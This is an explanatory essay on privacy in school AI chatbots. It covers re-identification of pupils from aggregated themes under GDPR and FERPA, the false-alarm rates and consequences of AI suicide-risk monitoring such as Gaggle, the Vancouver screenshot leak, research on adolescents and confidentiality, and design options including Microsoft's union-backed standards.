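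Suppose a local reporter obtains the governors' report. The school's newsletter has a photograph welcoming a pupil from Ukraine, and a parent confirms that she is the only newcomer in Year 9. The reporter can now identify her, so the theme fails the test. If the theme mentioned only pupils caring for a parent, the reporter would find it much harder to identify anyone, because no public list names those children. That version might pass the test, and it would probably pass under FERPA too.

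A test of whether a stranger could identify a student is little evidence of whether the student's tutor could. The Commissioner's earlier code of practice, from 2012, recognised that teachers, relatives and colleagues may be able to identify someone when an ordinary member of the public could not. A school should therefore test whether the people who will read the theme could identify the student from it, as well as whether a reporter could.

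England's Department for Education also expects AI products to produce reports of this kind. Under its product safety standards for generative AI, products should log pupils' activity, alert staff to harmful content and possible safeguarding disclosures, and report trends in attempts to reach prohibited content in a form that non-experts can understand. Suppliers should also protect personal data and assess the privacy risks. In a school of 96 pupils, a trend may reflect the behaviour of only two or three children, so the supplier would have to treat many of these reports as personal data.

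### Duties that come with personal data

A school may still produce and use a theme that identifies Oksana, but it takes on legal duties towards her.

**Access.** Under EU and UK law, Oksana can ask for a copy of her personal data. This would include her transcript and any facet or summary that the system can link to her account. The theme is harder to disclose, because the school would also have to protect the other pupils it describes. FERPA gives parents the right of access until the student turns 18 or enters college, so an American parent could read a summary of what a child had told a chatbot about home.

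Records about several pupils complicate access in the United States too. The Federal Register gives the example of a witness statement that John hit Michael with a backpack. Both boys' parents may read that sentence, but the school must remove the part about John and a third boy before it shows the statement to Michael's parents. Pupils or parents can also challenge mistakes, such as the label "anxious about sleep" given to the boy because of his biology homework on insomnia.

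Under the GDPR, a school must decide why it is collecting data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If it told pupils that it would analyse chats to plan wellbeing support, it could not simply use the results to find out who had cheated. American vendors that receive records as school officials also face limits on using and sharing them.

**Retention.** EU and UK law let a school keep personal data only for as long as it needs it. Deleting the original chats does not make the Year 9 theme anonymous, because the theme still points to Oksana. The EDPB recommends periodically rechecking anonymous data, since new technology and newly available information make identification easier. If someone who already had the themes stole the school's register, they might be able to link the themes to pupils. The themes could then become personal data in the thief's hands, and the school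 might have to report a breach.

EU and UK law require a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. AI analysis of children's private conversations would almost certainly qualify. The school could record who sees each screen and what they already know about the pupils. The EDPB also expects organisations to keep records of how they tested their anonymised data.

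Anonymising the chats is itself a use of personal data, so the school needs a legal basis for it and must meet stricter conditions for health information such as Oksana's mother's illness. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by promising that the dashboard will show only anonymous themes. The EDPB also says that organisations should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

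### Lawful but still recognisable

A school can comply with all these laws while people who know Oksana still recognise her. In the United States, it can publish the theme about pupils caring for a parent even though her friend will recognise her in it. In the EU, the chance of identification only has to be insignificant. If a theme is personal data, the school may still have a lawful reason to show it to the Year 9 teachers, all of whom would know which pupil had moved from abroad.

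Before sharing a theme, the school could ask someone who knows the year group to guess who is in it, and rewrite the theme if the guess is right. That person should be a staff member who is already allowed to read the chats, such as the counsellor. If the school asked the tutor instead, the check would show the tutor what Oksana had written.

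## Safety alerts, confidentiality and who sees what

A counsellor checks a theme before the school shares it so that nobody can recognise Oksana. But a safety alert names her on purpose, so her privacy depends on how often the software flags the wrong message and on who receives the alert.

### From a message to a knock on the door

At 11 p.m. on a Friday, Oksana writes to the school's chatbot, "I can't do this any more." She may mean her physics homework or the nights she spends checking on her mother, or she may be thinking about suicide.

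*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that monitor American pupils online and link what they flag to pupils' names. According to the companies' websites, software does the initial flagging at all 14, and 10 use AI for it. Twelve monitor pupils around the clock, wherever they are. Four give each pupil a "wellness" or "risk" score.

Older systems looked for keywords. GoGuardian's first version produced thousands of extraneous alerts, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), so the company added AI. Oksana's sentence contains no obvious keyword. A model that analyses the whole conversation may flag it, but it may also flag a boy who is only frustrated with fractions.

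Six of the 14 companies say that their staff check the flags, but company websites are an unreliable guide to this. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle, whose software covers about 6 million pupils, among the companies without reviewers. Yet *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes Gaggle employees checking a screenshot of each flagged item. If they think it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and if the danger seems imminent, it phones the school. In rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

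Gaggle's reviewer would see Oksana's sentence but know nothing about her mother. School staff know more about her, but the school is closed until Monday. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in Time that many schools automatically send suicide-risk alerts to the local police at weekends and in the holidays, because no staff are available. The first person to respond to Oksana's message could therefore be a police officer visiting her family, who arrived from Ukraine in January.

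*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, checks with the pupil before alerting staff. When the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says yes, the chatbot asks how serious the danger is, gives the number of a crisis line and helps the pupil write a safety plan, while school staff receive an email and a text. If the pupil says no, one of the company's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours to make sure. A pupil whose message was about homework could explain that, and teachers would never hear about it. But a pupil who hides a real danger may wait a day for help.

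### How often the alerts are right

Messages that signal danger are rare, so even good software mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose five of the school's 1,000 chats in a term come from pupils in real danger. Software that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises 24 alerts, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who dismisses half of the false alarms cuts the total to 14 and keeps the four real ones, but this means a stranger reads all 24 chats.

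*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district's previous system had produced many more false positives, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, but the superintendent still had to apologise to staff for non-urgent notifications that reached them outside working hours. A group of pupils has since sued the district, alleging "drag-net searches".

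The other third comes to more than 400 incidents that officials thought deserved attention, and the district says the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But officials' judgements don't establish whether the flagged pupils were really at risk. The RAND researchers wrote that no study had followed up flagged pupils to find out, or counted the pupils at risk whom the software missed. Lurye notes that companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates. RAND recommended that they share data so that others can evaluate the products, according to *New research explores the use of AI tools*, from the California School Boards Association (CSBA).

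RAND describes its 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, as a preliminary examination. It draws on earlier research and interviews with dozens of people, including school staff and parents. According to K-12 Dive, some staff and health workers described pupils at imminent risk whom the software had found and the school's other programmes would have missed. These accounts are good evidence that such cases exist, but not of how common they are. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in January 2025 that there was still not enough data to say how well these tools identify pupils at risk.

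There is even less evidence about conversations with chatbots. Klein reported that Securly flagged 2% of pupils' AI interactions as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of their searches. Pupils may tell chatbots more worrying things than they type into a search engine, or the newer detection may be less accurate. Securly's chief executive said that it was too early to explain the gap and that the company had spent years improving its system for searches.

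Little is known about what happens to pupils after an alert. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation. These interventions may have saved some of the children's lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging.

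### The case for alerts

Suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14. GoGuardian built its detection software after a pupil died by suicide at a school that was testing the company's web filter, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. A school that provides a chatbot and stores the chats will face the same question from parents after a pupil's suicide, because it had the pupil's words and a duty to look after the pupil. Gaggle's chief executive told Bryan and Lurye that a school would be held liable if a pupil's online activity turned into a threat.

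Many children who need help don't ask for it. *Characterizing Silence*, a study of adolescents who keep suicidal thoughts from family and friends, cites earlier research in which 22% of those with such thoughts had told nobody. A counsellor who waits for pupils to come forward can't reach these children, but some of them write to a chatbot. One pupil in Klein's report asked a chatbot to help draft an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts.

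People can make the same kind of confession to chatbots at home. *Hand in hand*, a 2025 survey report from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, cites a New York Times article about a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. His parents read the conversations only after his death.

A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who receives three or four alerts a month, told Bryan and Lurye that parents often have no idea until the school calls. In a district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately typed messages that the software would pass on, knowing which member of staff would read them.

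These cases are a strong argument for schools to accept a great many false alarms, as long as a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation. Missing a real danger may lead to a death. But in Tennessee, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans that a 13-year-old girl had made to friends on a chat tool linked to her school email. The police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A 2023 state law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

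The RAND researchers also heard of a school that suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor. Lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender pupils report more discipline because of monitoring than their classmates do, according to Education Week (2023).

### What Vancouver released

Reporters for a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation asked Vancouver Public Schools what kinds of content its monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged. Gaggle had saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. Officials sent the reporters links to the screenshots without realising that the links opened without a password. Anyone with the links, including the reporters, could open almost 3,500 documents with pupils' names on them.

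Pupils had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak. The files included poems, college essays and role-play sessions with AI chatbots. At least six pupils had potentially been outed to school officials by what they wrote about their sexuality or gender. One pupil had described racist bullying and slurs in an online survey whose unidentified author had falsely promised to keep the answers confidential.

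The release also exposed pupils who had never been in danger. The software had flagged an essay on the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. Between October 2023 and October 2024, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district, were the subject of an alert. At the district's arts school, the figure was about one in four. In Oksana's year group of 24, the district rate would mean about two children and the arts school rate about six.

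The district apologised. Gaggle changed its system so that screenshot links require a Gaggle login after 72 hours. Until then they still work without one, because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night and have to act quickly.

The disclosure required no attack or re-identification, because monitoring had already collected the most private things that thousands of children wrote and stored them under their names in one system designed for quick access. The reporters had asked for the types of content flagged, and the district gave them its alert files. A table of counts would have answered the request, showing, for example, more than 1,000 documents flagged for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence.

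### What young people tell someone who promises confidentiality

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised confidentiality with limits in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

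| What the doctor said | Pupils willing to return to that doctor |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Confidential, with limits | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

Either kind of promise also raised the share of pupils willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health, from 39% to 46.5%. A school that sends alerts can't honestly promise complete confidentiality. Stating the limits produced a result ten percentage points lower than that promise did, but nine points higher than not mentioning confidentiality. The pupils were responding to a recording and reported what they would do, not what they did. The study also involved a doctor rather than a chatbot, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

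Young people who have had suicidal thoughts also worry about confidentiality. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year and had seen a mental health professional. Of those who answered the question, 39% had never told that professional about the thoughts. Their most common reason was fear that the information would not stay confidential, which 133 of the 191 gave. Two-thirds of the whole sample said a guarantee of confidentiality would make them more likely to speak. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements and 84% of the participants were female, so the percentages may not hold for all young people.

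More than half also said they would be more likely to tell a professional who asked them directly. That supports Alongside's method of asking pupils directly.

Research on monitored pupils consists mostly of surveys and interviews. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's polls, the share of American high school students who thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed the risks fell from 63% to 52% in a year. Pupils in Lawrence ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?", according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). A girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her periods. The Vancouver counsellor said that pupils find a way round the software once they know it is flagging them.

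Young people now take some of these questions to chatbots. *Hand in hand* is based on a summer 2025 survey of 1,030 high school pupils, 42% of whom reported the use of AI for mental health support, companionship or escape from real life, according to Briefly's *Classrooms embraced AI*. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* describes this as 42% using chatbots "for emotional support", which omits companionship and escape and makes the figure more useful for promoting alerts.

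If monitoring makes pupils more guarded, alerts will identify fewer of the children they are meant for. In a hypothetical district, 20 pupils would write about suicidal thoughts to an unmonitored school chatbot. After the district announces alerts, five of them stay silent or use their own phones. The software flags 12 of the other 15 to the district, but the five lose any help the chatbot might have given them, such as a helpline number. The alerts are worthwhile if few of the 20 would have gone to a counsellor anyway and the 12 get real help, but not if the alerts mostly lead to suspensions and police visits. The RAND researchers found no records of how flagged pupils fared afterwards.

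### Separate systems and separate staff

A school could run its alerts and its statistics as two separate systems, with no login that opens both. Counsellors would receive the alerts in one. School leaders and governors would see counts and themes in the other, which would hold no names or screenshots. If Vancouver had done this, the office that answered the reporters would have had no links to send them.

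*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a 2026 paper on the ethical review of AI research, gives the example of a tool that estimates pupils' suicide risk for high school counsellors. A high score prompts a discreet approach to the pupil, but the counsellor can overrule the score. It stays out of the pupil's official record, and nobody may use it for discipline.

The Dutch programme described in *Development of an implementation plan for a school-based multimodal approach* uses staff from outside the school. The public health service screens pupils for depression and suicide risk, and its youth health workers see those at risk within 48 hours.

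Keeping alerts separate stops a governor who is curious about a figure of 3 for Year 9 from clicking through to the names. It also limits where the information can travel later. In the *Hand in hand* survey, 17% of teachers reported that their school or district had shared student information, such as grades and discipline records, with immigration enforcement. An alert that never enters the pupil's record is less likely to be shared along with it.

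This design requires institutions to buy a second system and train a second team. In a small school, it may make no difference in practice, because the Year 9 tutor may also be the person responsible for child protection.

Timing can also reconnect the two systems. If the dashboard's self-harm count goes from 0 to 1 on the morning the counsellor calls a girl out of physics, the whole class can infer that the alert was about her. The live dashboard should therefore leave out the number of alerts, which Lightspeed's currently displays. A school could report the total once a year, or leave that to the district.

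### Testing the chatbot with invented pupils

Schools and AI companies can do much of their chatbot testing without reading any child's messages. Testers can write scripts for invented pupils, such as a boy of 12 who mentions skipping meals while asking for a recipe, or a girl who chats about homework for ten minutes before saying she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow.

Because a chatbot's answers vary, the testers would run each script many times. If 300 runs produce no failure, the true failure rate for that script is probably below 1%. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives examples of what to look for: a safe system should refuse to elaborate on methods, recognise imminent danger, and detect whether a conversation is moving towards seeking help or towards isolation.

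The same scripts could test the alerts. The testers know which invented pupils are in danger, so they can count how many the software misses, which studies of real pupils have not shown. They could add homework essays about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* to see how many trigger a false alert.

Testing with scripted chats protects real pupils' privacy completely, since it uses none of their words. It takes staff time, and the school or vendor has to repeat it whenever the model changes. The scripts also cover only what their writers thought of, so they will miss a new dare or new slang. Even a perfect result would not show whether Oksana is safe tonight, so testing can replace routine reading of chats but not alerts.

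### Topics without transcripts

A teacher deciding what to cover next needs to know that half the class asked about energy and forces, but doesn't need to read the chat in which a student explains why she fell asleep during that lesson. A dashboard that shows topics and hides transcripts protects these side remarks, which are often more private than the question itself.

If the conversation text is hidden, nobody can check the label, so the boy with the biology homework would still be wrongly labelled "anxious about sleep". Hiding the text also doesn't protect a pupil when the topic itself is the secret, as when "pregnancy" appears beside a pupil's name or in the summary for a class with one pregnant girl.

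A school could keep the transcripts but restrict access to them. The counsellor would have to give a written reason to open one, and the school would notify a second member of staff and tell the pupil afterwards, unless telling the pupil would be dangerous. Vendors are moving towards wider access. Lightspeed advertises that districts can "actually read the prompts" and says alerts go to "counselors, site admins, and whoever knows that student".

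### A counsellor first

If alerts go to one trained person first, that person can decide who else needs to know. The Vancouver counsellor said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, which leaves room for judgement in the rest. Some children's problems are at home. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle, although most staff in the pilot had found it helpful. Six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied let parents see their child's information and alerts.

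This design needs a counsellor with time to spare. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. A RAND researcher told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors.

The obvious gap in responding to alerts is at night and on weekends. In British research described in *Behind the data*, pupils answered survey questions about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers passed the names of those at risk to schools, which had to follow up within 24 hours. The team held the surveys early in the week and avoided the days before holidays. Nobody can schedule when a pupil will write to a chatbot, so several districts could share a rota of clinicians. A nurse would then ring Oksana's home on Friday night before anyone considered sending the police.

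The law can also override the counsellor's discretion. In Tennessee, if the school had counted the girl's joke as a threat of mass violence, it would have had to report it to the police even if a counsellor had read it first and recognised it as a joke.

### Telling pupils where privacy ends

Pupils can't weigh the risk of being monitored if nobody has explained it to them. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) reports large gaps between what teachers say schools communicate about monitoring, often on a form that comes with the device, and what parents and pupils remember. In Durham, a teacher promised a class confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. The monitoring software Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private that a pupil had disclosed. According to a classmate, nobody in the room, including the teacher, knew that the school was trying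 out the software.

A useful notice would appear above the chat box, in words a 13-year-old can follow:

> Your teachers cannot read this chat. If the software flags a message because someone may be in danger, Ms Bell, the school counsellor, will read it and the messages around it. At night and at weekends, a nurse reads them instead. They will talk to you before they talk to your parents, unless waiting could put someone at risk.

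Every sentence in the notice has to be true, so few schools could display it today. A district that lets teachers read prompts through Securly would have to delete the first line. A district that forwards its weekend alerts to the police would have to name an officer instead of the nurse, and having to disclose this might lead it to reconsider the arrangement.

The notice protects pupils from surprise. Ford and colleagues' trial suggests that more young people seek help when they are told honestly about the limits of confidentiality than when confidentiality isn't mentioned. Some pupils will read the notice and write nothing, or use a phone that the school doesn't monitor, but children without their own device can't switch. The RAND researchers found that in many districts, families who refuse monitoring have to supply their own computer.

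### Small groups and fixed reports

The remaining designs apply only to counts and themes.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge small groups, for example Years 9 and 10 | One pupil among 48 is harder to pick out than one among 24 | The counsellor can't see whether Year 9 differs from Year 10 | Another report gives one of the two year groups separately, or everyone in the merged group has the same answer |
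| Publish nothing about small groups | The newcomers' lunch group never appears on a screen | The smallest groups may have the greatest needs, and nobody outside the counselling team can argue for them with figures | Readers subtract the published groups from the school's total |
| Publish fixed reports instead of offering filters | A governor can't isolate Oksana with three clicks | A head teacher with a new question must wait for somebody to check a new table | The fixed tables overlap, or weekly editions reveal who has joined or left |

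Fixed reports are the easiest of these measures to adopt and do the most to make the others practical. Staff can check one table a term for differencing, but they can't check every view that a set of filters can produce. A school that already has a dashboard would have to switch off its filters and pupil searches for most users, or ask the vendor to do so.

### A counselling service

Counsellors outside schools have a much higher bar for breaking confidentiality than Gaggle's reviewers, who pass on anything that might be serious. McGillivray and colleagues write that psychologists in Australia, the United States and Britain have no legal obligation to report a client's suicide risk unless the danger is immediate and specific and only reporting can avert it.

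Suppose a counselling charity with 40 young clients offers them a chatbot between sessions. If a client sent a message like Oksana's, it would go to her own counsellor, who would know about her mother's illness and could ask what she meant. The charity's funder would learn only how many clients there were and how long they waited. It would not see what they talked about, because with 40 clients almost any topic would involve too few people to publish. If the funder wanted to know whether the chatbot was safe, the charity could show it the results of tests with invented clients.

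The drawback is that the charity hears about some dangers later than a monitoring company would, or never. Its counsellors can also misjudge when to break confidentiality, and McGillivray and colleagues describe widespread confusion about this among professionals. A high threshold for breaking confidentiality also doesn't help if clients don't know about it. The 39% who had kept their suicidal thoughts to themselves hid them from a professional who was already treating them.

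A school could use the counselling rule for its chatbot, but its pupils have less choice than the charity's clients. The clients chose to come, and the charity can ask them to agree to the terms. Pupils have to attend school, and many have to use its devices.

### Microsoft's promises to schools

In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to privacy and safety standards drawn up by the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the US. A district can add them to its contract with the company, which makes them legally enforceable. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* lists some of the ten principles. Microsoft may not train AI models on data from pupils or teachers, or offer "companion-style" chatbots designed to make users emotionally attached. It must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it breaks the terms, a district can end the contract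 and seek damages. Anthropic has since adopted the same standards, and about two dozen districts have expressed interest in adding them to their contracts with Microsoft.

On 2 December Microsoft published "Understanding AI for Schools", a guide for parents and teachers. It explains how the company's education products work and how much control administrators have over them, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026).

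Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did not address parents' concerns about pupils' wellbeing and learning. Amelia Vance, a lawyer who specialises in student privacy, said the standards were far from the first such effort led by industry. New York announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school pupils shortly before Microsoft signed, and Los Angeles restricted AI for pupils of all ages.

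The ban on companion chatbots may matter for confidentiality, because a pupil attached to a chatbot probably tells it more. The other principles Keierleber lists govern what the company does with the data, but most of the harm in Vancouver and Tennessee came from what schools and police did with it. A 72-hour breach notice would not have stopped Vancouver's officials from sending the links themselves. Districts negotiating a contract anyway could ask for terms that would have helped, such as a minimum number of pupils behind every figure, separate logins for alerts, and a date by which the vendor deletes the screenshots of false alarms.
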